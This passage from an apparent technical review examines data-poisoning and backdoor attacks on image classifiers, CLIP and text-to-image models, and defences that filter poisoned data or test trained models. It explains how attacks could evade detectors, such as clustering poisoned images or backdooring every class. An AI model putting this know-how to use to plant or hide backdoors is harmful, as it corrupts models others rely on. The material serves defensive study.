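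Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger, one with 5 million learned it in some training runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time. Growth in model size has probably helped attackers, at least within this range, whatever the effect of more data.

A 2025 study found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough to attack language models of different sizes. Such experiments take a lot of computing power for image-text models, and work after Carlini and Terzis has often stayed with the same small dataset of 3 million images. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a paper on defences, used this dataset partly because it suited the available storage and computing power. *CleanCLIP* poisoned 1,500 images, a higher rate than Carlini and Terzis needed.

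### A thousand images among 400 million

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) used a much larger dataset, LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million captioned web images. They assumed that an attacker had gained control of some of the images but could not change the captions. They replaced the images only in their own copy, so nobody else received the poisoned data.

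In one part of the trial, the researchers chose ten ImageNet classes. For the class "apple", for example, they found 1,000 images with "apple" in the caption and replaced them all with copies of a single unrelated picture, so that the trained model would classify that picture as an apple. The attack worked for six of the ten classes.

In the other part, they wanted a filter to flag harmless pictures as unsafe. The image generator Stable Diffusion comes with a safety filter that compares an image's CLIP vector with those of forbidden concepts. For each of ten harmless pictures, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images whose entries in the dataset were marked unsafe. The filter then flagged nine of the ten. (The main text gives the success rate as above 90 per cent, but the appendix gives 90.)

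These attacks targeted single pictures and planted no trigger. They show that targeted poisoning can work in a dataset of 400 million images, even with unchanged captions, but not that 1,000 poisoned images would be enough to plant a trigger that works on any picture.

The figures of 60 and 90 per cent are also rough, because each comes from ten attempts in a single trained model. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 26 and 88 per cent. The poison rate of 0.00025 per cent is for one target, but the model was trained on all 20 attacks at once. Together they replaced 20,000 images, about 0.005 per cent of the data, and they may have helped or hindered one another.

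The trial doesn't settle whether success depends on the number of poisoned images or their share of the dataset. Compared with the three copies among 3 million, the attacker used over 300 times as many images but only 2.5 times the share, and the success rates were similar (60 and 40 per cent). This suggests that the share matters, but Carlini and colleagues tried only one poison count, so a few dozen images might have worked just as well.

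### Changing what a prompt produces

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion turn a written prompt into a picture. During training, a computer adds random noise ε to an image, usually in a compressed form, and the model has to predict the noise from the noisy version z_t, the step t (which fixes the amount of noise) and the caption y. It minimizes the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε_θ is the model's prediction and τ(y) here stands for the encoded caption. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt. If enough of the training pictures with "dog" in the caption show cats, the predictions that minimize the loss for "dog" lead to cats.

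Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Nightshade* that even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. In a LAION collection of 600 million images, over 92 per cent of the nouns they examined each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04 per cent of the collection. An attacker trying to corrupt one concept therefore has to compete only with the clean pictures of that concept and closely related ones.

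They first tried mismatching pictures and captions. They trained a model from scratch on 1 million pairs, with about 2,260 clean pairs per concept. Five hundred mismatched pairs corrupted the concept 77 per cent of the time, as judged by a CLIP classifier, and a thousand did so 92 per cent of the time. But mismatched pairs, such as a picture of a cat with the caption "dog", are easy to filter out.

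Nightshade hides the mismatch. The attacker takes a real picture x of a dog with a matching caption, has an image generator make a typical picture x_a of a cat, and looks for a small change δ that minimizes

‖F(x + δ) − F(x_a)‖²

Here F gives the features an image generator computes, and a limit on LPIPS keeps the change faint. A person sees a dog, but the model trains on features close to those of a cat. The generated cats are all typical examples, so the poisoned pictures change the model in the same direction, while the effects of the varied clean pictures partly cancel out.

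Fifty of these pictures corrupted a concept 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and 200 did so more than 84 per cent of the time. When the attacker and victim used different models, 200 pictures succeeded at least 72 per cent of the time. An attack counted as successful if the classifier assigned the generated picture to a different concept, which also happened up to 8 per cent of the time with clean models.

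These counts should be compared with the number of clean images of the same subject in the same round of training. Three of the four models that Shan and colleagues attacked were existing ones, such as Stable Diffusion XL, which they updated with 100,000 new image-caption pairs. The word "dog" appears in about 0.1 per cent of captions, so the new data would have included roughly 100 clean dog pictures. A hundred poisoned ones would have made up about half of all the dog pictures in the update. The update did not reuse the hundreds of millions of images the models had learned from earlier.

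When Shan and colleagues varied the amount of clean data in training from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed grew in proportion. On average, the attacker needed about 2 per cent of the number of clean images related to the concept. The large models were originally trained on an average of 986,000 related images per concept, so if the same ratio held, the attacker would need about 20,000 poisoned images. The number needed therefore depends on the amount of clean data about the same subject rather than the size of the whole dataset, as one would expect of an attack that has to override what the model learns from clean images.

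The damage is hard to undo with further training. One model poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84 per cent of the time after an update with 200,000 clean pairs. The damage also spreads to related words. With 100 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time on the targeted concept and 76 per cent on its closest neighbours, such as "puppy" for "dog". On distant concepts the rate was 5 per cent, no higher than for a clean model.

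Shan and colleagues also claim that a moderate number of such attacks can disable a whole model. When they poisoned 250 concepts, the model's pictures scored worse on standard measures than those of a 2017 generator, even for prompts that nobody had attacked. But at 100 pictures per concept, this took 25,000 poisoned pictures. If the update contained the usual 100,000 clean pairs, poisoned pictures made up a fifth of its data.

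### Logos without a trigger

Nightshade makes a model fail at a chosen subject. In *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the attacker instead wants a company's logo to appear in pictures of all kinds. The researchers used an image model to blend a logo into suitable places in the training pictures, such as the side of a backpack, and left the captions unchanged. A generator later fine-tuned on this dataset adds the logo even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

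For comparison, Jang and colleagues also tried two versions with a trigger in the prompt. In one, they added the words "4K, high quality" to captions, and in the other they put the logo only on backpacks. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures that contained the logo after they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures from the generator Midjourney:

| Share of poisoned pictures | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "Backpack" |
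|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 5% | – | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| 10% | – | 51.5 | 61.0 |
| 25% | 10.5 | 65.0 | 78.5 |
| 50% | 25.6 | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0 | – | – |

Without a trigger, the attacker had to poison every picture to get the same result as poisoning 5 per cent of them with a trigger. This is because every clean picture teaches the model that pictures normally have no logo. When the attack uses a trigger, only the clean pictures paired with the trigger words counteract it, and there may be few of them.

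An attacker can hardly poison a quarter of a web-scale dataset, so silent branding mainly threatens people who download a small, ready-made dataset for fine-tuning. They might well not notice the poisoning. In a test with 25 altered and 25 original pictures, people rarely identified the altered ones as manipulated. The poisoned model's pictures also matched their prompts about as well as before. A second model that Jang and colleagues trained on the first one's output also produced the logo, so the logo could spread without further work by the attacker.

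### Removing the poison

Shan and colleagues offered Nightshade as a way for artists to deter companies from training on their work without permission, and people downloaded the program 250,000 times in five days. Its poisoned images were hard to filter out by simple means. For example, removing images with unusually high loss eliminated only 141 of 300 poisoned ones, and the remaining 159 were more than enough for the attack to work.

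But a public tool also lets a model's developer produce as many poisoned examples as she likes. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such examples to train a network to recognise the perturbations. It detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. At that rate, a developer would miss about two in 10,000 poisoned pictures, far fewer than the attack needs.

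LightShed can also clean the pictures. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the network suppresses the content of a picture x and amplifies the pattern of the perturbation, which gives an estimate δ̂. Subtracting it restores something close to the original:

x_clean = x − δ̂

The developer can then train on the picture, which is what the artist wanted to prevent. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that ready-made image-editing models can defeat protective perturbations, so a developer may not need a special tool.

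An attacker who keeps the method secret has an advantage over an artist who uses a public program, because the defender has no examples to learn from. Foerster and colleagues report that one LightShed model can recognise several kinds of perturbation, but the schemes they name, Nightshade and the older tool Glaze, are both public. Subtracting a faint perturbation also wouldn't help against silent branding, where the logo is part of the picture.

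### Universal backdoors in these models

None of these attacks is a universal backdoor. Carlini and Terzis gave each model one trigger with one target class, and Schneider and colleagues used CLIP only as a surrogate. If an attacker needed 300 images for each of 1,000 classes to succeed about 50 per cent of the time, the total would be 300,000 images, or a tenth of Conceptual Captions. If coded triggers worked as well as they did on ImageNet with two images per class, 2,000 images, or about 0.07 per cent of the dataset, might be enough.

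CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so an attacker would have to base the codes on something else, perhaps caption vectors. A trigger could then work even for a class nobody had thought of before training, if the model had learned what each part of the code means. But the attacker would again have to make sure that the image network learned the code, rather than the caption network adapting to the poisoned pairs.

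A universal backdoor would be less useful in an image generator, because the trigger would normally be part of the prompt, and whoever writes the prompt can already ask for almost any picture. It would mainly help someone who can insert a few characters into other people's prompts. Nightshade's effect on related words is a little like the transfer between classes that lets universal backdoors work with few poisoned images, but it weakens quickly as the words become less related, whereas Schneider and colleagues' coded triggers helped the attack transfer between classes that had little in common.

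## Finding poisoned images in a training set

A defender who has the training set can try to find the poisoned images and delete them. Comparing pixels rarely works, because two ordinary photographs of birds usually differ far more than a photograph differs from its poisoned copy. Most filters therefore begin by training a model on the suspect data and comparing the representations it computes. A backdoor in this first model does no harm, because the defender deletes the suspicious images and trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

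These filters assume that poisoned images lie apart from clean ones in the model's representation. This assumption is reasonable because the trigger strongly predicts the label. Training therefore makes the model respond strongly to the trigger, and that response should move all the poisoned images in the same direction.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for this direction in one class at a time. Let R(xᵢ) be the representation of image i and R̄ the average over all n images with the same label. The defender subtracts R̄ from each representation and finds the unit vector v along which the results vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix of centred representations, or equivalently the top eigenvector of their covariance. Each image then gets an outlier score:

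τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

If the poisoned images lie far from the clean ones, they increase the spread of the points in their direction, so the top singular vector v turns towards them and they get high scores. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, marked cars labelled "cat" raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The same calculation on raw pixels did not separate the poisoned images from the clean ones.

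With 250 poisoned images, or 5 per cent of a class, the backdoor worked about 90 per cent of the time. After filtering and retraining, the model misclassified triggered images about as rarely as a clean model did. The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and, without knowing which class is the target, delete 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 250, the defender would delete 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, and at least 3,500 of them would be clean.

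### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) divides the images in each class into two groups instead of scoring them. It takes the outputs of the last hidden layer, reduces them to ten dimensions, and applies 2-means clustering, which places two centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from the points to their nearest centres.

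The algorithm always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender has to check whether one of them is poison. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, so a small group is suspicious. A slower but more reliable test is to train another model without the group and then use it to classify the images left out. If it classifies most of a group labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, the labels are probably wrong. The defender can also look at a mosaic of the group's images.

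On handwritten digits with 10 per cent poison, this method correctly classified 99.97 per cent of images as clean or poisoned, compared with 58.6 per cent for clustering raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs with 15 or 33 per cent poison. When 10 per cent or less of a traffic-sign class was poisoned, the researchers could not plant a backdoor, so there was none to detect.

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) retested both methods on CIFAR-10, using poisoned images with a small white patch and wrong labels. The table gives the spectral method's AUC, the probability that it scores a random poisoned image higher than a random clean one (50 per cent for guessing).

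| Poison rate | Poison as a share of the target class | Attack success | Spectral AUC | Poisoned images found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 93.4% | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 81.1% | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 54.5% | 0% |

At a poison rate of 10 per cent, the attacker adds 5,000 images to a class that already has 5,000, so the poisoned images are no longer a minority. Tamang's version of clustering ignores any group larger than 35 per cent of its class, and it flagged nothing. In the spectral method, the average R̄ lies halfway between the two equal groups, so clean images score as high as poisoned ones. Tamang trained a small network for only ten passes through the data, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

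Such filters have also been less effective against attacks designed to keep poisoned images close to clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral filter against an attack of this kind, on a class of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 images the filter picked out was poisoned, although a random choice of 135 would have included about 17.

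### Two poisoned images among 1,300

Universal backdoors poison only a very small share of each class. The smallest attack by Schneider and colleagues poisoned two of the roughly 1,300 images in each class.

Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which the spectral method works. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average representations of the clean and the poisoned images in a class, ε the poisoned share, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The top singular vector separates nearly all the poisoned images from the clean ones if

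‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

When 5 per cent of a class is poisoned, 6/ε is 120, so the averages must be √120, or about 11, standard deviations apart. With two poisoned images among 1,300, 6/ε is 3,900, and the required distance is about 62 standard deviations.

The share of poisoned images matters because they must change the shape of the whole cloud to be detected this way. They add a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖μ_D − μ_W‖² along the line between the averages. If the averages are 11 standard deviations apart, a 5 per cent share adds almost 6σ², which is easy to detect, but two images in 1,300 add less than 0.2σ². The direction of greatest variance then probably reflects an ordinary difference between the clean images, such as whether a teapot stands on a table or in a shop window.

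The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may succeed at much smaller distances on real images. Tran and colleagues call the constant 6 "somewhat arbitrary", and their proof relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which has to hold even for distributions with many extreme values. A defender can also delete more than the three images per class given by the 1.5 rule.

Clustering has similar trouble when only two images are poisoned. Suppose the clean images form a bell-shaped cloud with standard deviation s. Splitting n points down the middle reduces the total squared distance by about 0.64ns², while splitting off m poisoned images at a distance D reduces it by roughly mD². With n = 1,300 and m = 2, splitting off the poison gives the larger reduction only if D is more than about 20s. With 65 poisoned images, or 5 per cent, a distance of less than 4s is enough.

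A filter that ignored class labels could examine all 2,000 poisoned images together. If those images share a direction, 2,000 examples would allow a much better estimate of it than two do. The spectral condition would be no easier to meet, however, because the poisoned fraction is still about 0.16 per cent (2,000 out of 1.28 million) and σ² would now include the differences between classes.

Poisoned images might share a common pattern in an early layer, where the network could represent the presence of a black-and-white grid in the same way for every class. By the last layer, the network has to map the triggers to 1,000 different classes, which probably scatters the poisoned images. Older filters usually use one of the last layers, so a defender might do better with an earlier one. Schneider and colleagues mainly tested ways of repairing a trained model, so their results don't show whether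 this would work. They did try STRIP, which overlays other pictures on an image and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same, but its many false alarms made the attack hard to detect.

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) tested existing defences on datasets with several separate backdoors, and every one failed in at least some cases. The spectral filter, set to remove 15 per cent of the data, did best of these defences on CIFAR-10 but failed on German traffic signs.

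### Poisoned images without close neighbours

Poisoned images can also be easier to detect when they are rare. Huang and colleagues studied CLIP models, where class-by-class filters do not apply. They found that backdoor images lie in a separate region from clean ones. When a sample of the data contains only a few backdoor images, most of their nearest neighbours are clean images that are far away.

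Huang and colleagues measure this with older methods for finding outliers. One is the simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF. Let d_k(q) be the distance from a point q to its k-th nearest neighbour, and N_k(q) the set of its k nearest neighbours. Then

SLOF_k(q) = (1/k) Σ d_k(q)/d_k(o), summed over all o in N_k(q)

A score near 1 means q is about as closely surrounded as its neighbours are, and a high score means it is more isolated than they are.

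For example, put five clean images at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line and a poisoned one at 10, and let k = 2. The poisoned image's nearest neighbours are at 4 and 3, so d₂ is 7. For the image at 4, the second-nearest neighbour is 2 away, and for the image at 3 it is 1 away. The score of the poisoned image is

½ (7/2 + 7/1) = 5.25

The clean image at 2 has neighbours at 1 and 3, and d₂ is 1 for all three, so its score is 1.

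Comparing every image with millions of others would be slow, so Huang and colleagues compared images within random batches of 2,048 image-caption pairs, with k = 16. At a poison rate of 0.01 per cent, only about one batch in five contains a poisoned image. The table shows how well SLOF worked on Conceptual Captions with two kinds of image network. "False alarms" is the share of clean pairs that the defender would have to flag to catch 95 per cent of the poisoned ones.

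| Attack | Poison rate | Image network | AUC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | ResNet-50 | 99.86% | 0.25% |
| Patch, correct captions | 0.07% | ResNet-50 | 97.10% | 11.2% |
| Three triggers, one target | 0.1% | ResNet-50 | 99.66% | 0.21% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | ResNet-50 | 98.74% | 4.4% |
| Patch | 0.1% | Vision transformer | 96.42% | 22.9% |
| Patch, correct captions | 0.07% | Vision transformer | 71.48% | 79.1% |

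On the first attack, a defence that looks for images with unusually low loss had an AUC of only 28 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The weaker results on vision transformers are a minor problem, because a defender can filter the data with a ResNet and then train any model on what remains. Correct captions and the rise in false alarms when the triggers have several targets are more serious problems.

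Huang and colleagues scored the dataset in 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors. They could download only 2.3 million of its 3 million pairs because many links had expired. The 15 minutes also exclude training the first model, which took around 100 GPU hours.

They then deleted the 10 per cent of pairs that ranked highest on a score closely related to SLOF and retrained the model. The success rate of the patch attack fell from 100 per cent to zero, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 17.0 to 16.2 per cent. Two other attacks still succeeded 9.6 and 15 per cent of the time. The deletion did little damage partly because web datasets contain a lot of junk. Many of the highest-scoring images were placeholders for pictures that were no longer available. The search also found a backdoor that nobody had planted on purpose.

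### When poisoned images crowd together

The method depends on poisoned images having clean neighbours. Suppose the line in the example has poisoned images at 10, 10.1 and 10.2. The two nearest neighbours of the middle one are now the other poisoned images, and its score is

½ (0.1/0.2 + 0.1/0.2) = 0.5

which is lower than that of a clean image. The other two score 1.5. An attacker could therefore hide poisoned images by adding more of them, as long as they end up close together.

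When Huang and colleagues raised the poison rate to 10 per cent, a batch contained about 205 poisoned images, and the AUC of SLOF fell to 63 per cent. Increasing k, the number of neighbours, from 16 to 256 restored it to 99.99 per cent. But the number of neighbours does not fully explain when the method fails, because detection was still perfect at a poison rate of 1 per cent, when a batch contained about 20 poisoned images and k was 16.

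An attack with 2,000 poisoned images among 1.28 million would put only about three in a batch, which should be too few to hide one another. But they may not be isolated in the first place, because training a classifier with a universal backdoor moves an image with the ambulance trigger towards the real ambulances, where it may have many clean neighbours. Huang and colleagues tested CLIP models with at most three triggers, so their success does not show that the method would work on a universal attack.

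### False alarms among a million images

Even an accurate filter flags mostly clean images when poison is rare. Suppose a filter catches 95 per cent of poisoned images and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. On ImageNet-1K with 2,000 poisoned images, the result would be approximately:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1,900 | 100 |
| Clean | 12,800 | 1,265,200 |

In general, if π is the poisoned share of the dataset, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged images that are poisoned is

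πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here it is about 13 per cent. The best false-alarm rate for the 0.01 per cent patch attack above was 0.25 per cent, but the poison was rarer. In a dataset of 2.3 million pairs, the filter would catch about 219 of the 230 poisoned pairs and flag 5,750 clean ones, so about one flagged pair in 27 would be poisoned.

This matters little to a defender who just wants a safe model. She can delete all 14,700 flagged images and lose little more than 1 per cent of the data. That would leave 100 poisoned images, or one for every ten classes. Schneider and colleagues did not test so few, but most triggers would have no examples of their own left, and even with two poisoned images per class, the attacker could not control some classes. If the attacker had aimed all 2,000 poisoned images at one class, the remaining 100 might be enough, since Turner and colleagues used only 75 to plant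 a backdoor in a smaller dataset.

Proving that someone attacked the dataset is much harder. The filter would flag about 12,800 images even if nobody had tampered with the data. The defender can draw a conclusion from a total of 14,700 only if she knows that the false-alarm rate on her own data is 1 per cent and not 1.15. Someone therefore has to look at the flagged images. About 13 in a random hundred would have a black-and-white grid in the corner, which would be convincing evidence of an attack.

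Poisoned images are harder to spot by eye when the changes are faint and the labels are correct. According to *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), 48 professional annotators in an earlier study missed over 86 per cent of such images. A filter could therefore remove most of the poisoned images without anyone being able to show that they had been poisoned.

### Filters that use checked images

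Two filters from 2026 assume that the defender has already checked a few images by hand. In *SCR*, she has 30 clean images from each class. For every suspect image with features h, the method finds the mixture of clean images from the same class that comes closest to it, and keeps what is left over:

r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ

The hⱼ are the features of the clean images, and the weights αⱼ are nonnegative and sum to 1. A weighted average of clean bird features can account for an unusual pose or background in a bird picture, but should not be able to account for a trigger.

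An image with a large remainder r can still be harmless, since 30 pictures do not cover every kind of bird. For each class, the method therefore estimates a shift that many of the remainders share. It keeps every image in a class unless the class's shift is far larger than the median over all classes. In classes with such a large shift, it scores each image by how far r points in the direction of the shift, and flags images that score much higher than the clean references.

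The method found at least 98 per cent of the poisoned images in every test, across twelve attacks and three datasets. One of the attacks was designed to weaken the separation between clean and poisoned images. The false-alarm rate averaged 1.96 per cent on CIFAR-10, 0.43 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 0.23 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. The method flagged no images in unpoisoned versions of the three datasets, which makes it more useful than most filters for deciding whether an attack took place.

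The average false-alarm rate does not show how false alarms are distributed across classes. If only the target class stands out, all the false alarms come from that class. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 1.96 per cent is about 970 clean images, or almost a fifth of a class. After retraining, accuracy on the target class averaged 92.95 per cent, compared with 95.26 per cent when the researchers removed all the poisoned images and no clean ones.

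None of the twelve attacks was universal. *SCR* assumes a single target class and leaves attacks with several targets to future work. If an attacker poisons every class to a similar extent, every class may be close to the median, and the method would then keep all the images. Skipping the comparison between classes raises the average false-alarm rate to between 47 and 63 per cent, so it is not a solution. In every test, the poisoned images made up at least about 9 per cent of the target class, about 60 times the share in the smallest universal attack. At 30 checked images per class, ImageNet-1K would require 30,000.

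Han and colleagues assume that the defender also has a few images that an expert has confirmed to be poisoned. They train a network on a separate dataset to place similar images close together, so their method, SAGE, does not depend on how a poisoned model represents its training data. Each suspect image x gets the score

g(x) = Σ exp(λs(x, xⱼ)) gⱼ / Σ exp(λs(x, xⱼ))

Both sums run over the checked images xⱼ. The number gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, s is the cosine similarity between two images' features, and a larger λ gives the most similar images a larger share of the weight. Suppose λ = 5 and x has a similarity of 0.9 to one poisoned image and 0.5 to each of two clean ones. The weights are about 90, 12 and 12, so the score is 90/114, or 0.79.

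Han and colleagues tested SAGE on seven clean-label attacks. Three were targeted attacks without a trigger. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in each of these three while deleting less than 2 per cent of the data, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time. The other four attacks were backdoors, including Narcissus. Han and colleagues report that only one rival method reduced the backdoors' success significantly further, but it deleted so much data that the model's accuracy fell below 50 per cent.

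The seven attacks did not include a universal one either. If the trigger is a visible grid, a single confirmed example would let the defender search every image for a grid in the same corner. If each class has its own faint pattern, as in IU, one confirmed example would show only one of 1,000 patterns. That example might help the defender find poisoned images from similar classes, whose patterns are related, but the defender would probably need confirmed examples from many parts of the dataset.

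## Testing and repairing a trained model

A defender who gets a trained model from someone else usually has no training data to filter. She can test the model for a backdoor before using it, watch for triggered images during use, or try to remove the backdoor. She may not be able to remove a backdoor she finds, and filtering out triggered images leaves the backdoor in the model.

### Searching for a trigger

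*Neural Cleanse* (2019) describes one of the best-known tests of a finished model. To make a clean model classify every picture as a bird, someone would normally have to change a large part of each picture. If the model has a backdoor for "bird", a small pattern is enough. The defender doesn't know the pattern, so she uses the model to search for one, a procedure called trigger inversion. For each class c, she looks for the pattern p and the mask m that minimize

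Σ L(f((1 − m)x + mp), c) + λ Σ m

The sum on the left is over a set of clean images x, and the sum on the right is over the pixels. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The loss is small when the model classifies the altered images as c. λ determines how heavily large masks are penalised.

The defender now has a mask size s_c for every class and looks for one that is unusually small. She measures how far each size lies from the median:

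|s_c − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. Suppose a model has seven classes with mask sizes of 12, 85, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 120 pixels. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10. Each class's score is its distance from the median divided by 1.48 times the MAD, so the class with the 12-pixel mask scores 88/14.8, or 5.9. This is above the usual limit of 2, and the next highest score is 1.3. The defender concludes that the class with the 12-pixel mask is the target. She can then train the model to ignore the trigger by adding her approximate copy of it to clean images and keeping their correct labels.

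The search is slow because every class needs its own optimisation. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of more than eight days for a model with 250 classes. At that rate, a model with 1,000 classes would take over a month.

### When every class has a trigger

Suppose instead that the model has a universal backdoor and the seven mask sizes are 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 14 pixels. The median is 12, the MAD is 1, and the highest score is 2/1.48, or about 1.3. The model passes the test even though a tiny pattern can send images into any of its classes, because the test compares the classes with one another and the attacker has backdoored them all. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* that an attacker might train a backdoor into every class to counter another defence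 that also looks for an outlying class.

The masks are still suspiciously small. If the defender had several clean models for the same task, with median mask sizes between 90 and 110 pixels, a median of 12 pixels in the tested model would reveal the backdoor. K-Arm, an existing inversion method, does not compare classes. According to Berta and colleagues, it reports a backdoor whenever it finds a trigger smaller than a fixed threshold.

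It is unclear how well this would work on real universal backdoors. Schneider and colleagues used Neural Cleanse only to repair their models, and they report the attack's success rate afterwards but not the mask sizes. Mask size is also a poor way to detect some triggers. The black-and-white patch is small, but the blended grid and IU's faint patterns cover the whole image, so to find them the defender would have to look for an unusually faint pattern rather than an unusually small one.

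### Comparing whole models

Berta and colleagues compare a suspect model with clean ones directly. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer and asks a company to train a model on the authority's own data, using a known training recipe. The authority also trains a small pool of models itself, some clean and some with backdoors. It then gives the company's model θ the score

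s(θ) = median of d(θ, θᵢ) over the clean models θᵢ

where d measures how differently two models respond to the same inputs. Clean models also differ a little from one another, because training starts from random weights. The authority therefore sets its threshold where it best separates the clean models in the pool from the others.

The method needs fewer than 30 models and often separated clean and backdoored ones completely. It worked most reliably when the authority asked the company to use adversarial training, which trains the model on images perturbed to raise its loss. The backdoors were semantic, meaning that unusual but natural pictures, rather than an added pattern, activate them. Berta and colleagues planted each backdoor in only one class because they expected this to change the model least and so be hardest to detect. By the same reasoning, a universal backdoor should make a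 model differ more from clean ones, but they did not test any.

A victim of data poisoning would have trouble using this method, because it requires clean training data. If she trained reference models on the poisoned dataset, they would learn the same backdoor. She could use a dataset from another source, but then the models might differ simply because the datasets do.

Lin and colleagues tested models backdoored with IU, their universal attack with faint triggers, using two existing detectors. BARBIE examines the last part of the network and counts how many of its measurements violate limits derived from clean models. MM-BD looks for a class in which the model can become unusually confident. The results were:

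| Poison rate | BARBIE violations (5 needed for an alarm) | MM-BD p-value (below 0.05 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 2 | 0.075 |
| 0.39% | 3 | 0.120 |
| 0.62% | 4 | 0.129 |

All three models passed both tests, but the BARBIE result is weak evidence that IU is hard to detect. Lin and colleagues had only a few clean models when they set the limit of five violations, and they do not report how many violations a clean model has. If clean models usually had none, even two would be suspicious. The number of violations also rose with the poison rate, as it would if BARBIE were responding to the backdoor. At the lowest poison rate, MM-BD gave a p-value of 0.075, which is close to the limit. A clean model should produce a value that low only about 7.5 per cent of the time.

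### Catching triggered images

STRIP, the 2019 method that overlays other pictures on an image, checks images as they arrive. An ordinary photograph of a frog may become a "frog", a "teapot" or something else, depending on the picture blended into it. If the image carries a strong trigger, the model should keep choosing the target class. STRIP measures the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy

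H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c, and averages H over the mixtures. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.49 bits, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.16. The defender rejects images whose average entropy is unusually low.

STRIP does not compare classes, so a universal backdoor has no obvious advantage over other backdoors in evading it. Against the attack of Schneider and colleagues, STRIP had an AUC of 0.879 for the patch and 0.687 for the blended grid. At a threshold that falsely flagged 10 per cent of clean images, it missed 39 per cent of images with the patch and 68 per cent of those with the grid. The difference fits the way STRIP works, because blending in another picture weakens a faint grid more than a patch of solid black and white. Schneider and colleagues do not report a STRIP test of random triggers, so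 it isn't clear whether the coding of the triggers affected these results.

Lin and colleagues ran STRIP and two newer methods on IU. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values of an image and checks whether the prediction stays the same, and IBD-PSC scales some of the model's parameters instead. The table gives the AUC, which they call AUROC:

| Poison rate | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
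| 0.16% | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 0.39% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.62% | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the attack becomes undetectable at the lowest poison rate. But an AUC of 0.27 is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the detector usually scores clean images higher than triggered ones. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC to 0.73, and STRIP's from 0.31 to 0.69. Both detectors therefore do respond to IU's triggers, but in the opposite direction to what their designers expected. Perhaps blending the images weakens IU's faint noise, and what remains makes the model less certain than it would be about an ordinary mixture.

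A defender could not simply reverse every score, though, because IBD-PSC worked better with its normal scores at the two higher poison rates, and the defender does not know the poison rate. An AUC of about 0.7 would also mean many false alarms. These results suggest that IU is hard to detect with current tools, but not undetectable.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and distillation

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of trusted images. None of these images contains the trigger, so fine-tuning does not directly train the model to ignore it. The backdoor weakens only as a side effect, when the weights it depends on change for other reasons, such as weight decay. This common setting pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each step, so connections the model does not need for the clean images gradually weaken.

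Fine-pruning first removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images. This should disable the backdoor if the removed neurons include those that respond only to the trigger, like the ones Gu and colleagues found in a BadNets model. The defender then fine-tunes the model to recover lost accuracy. Fine-pruning works less well if the neurons that respond to the trigger also help to recognise ordinary objects.

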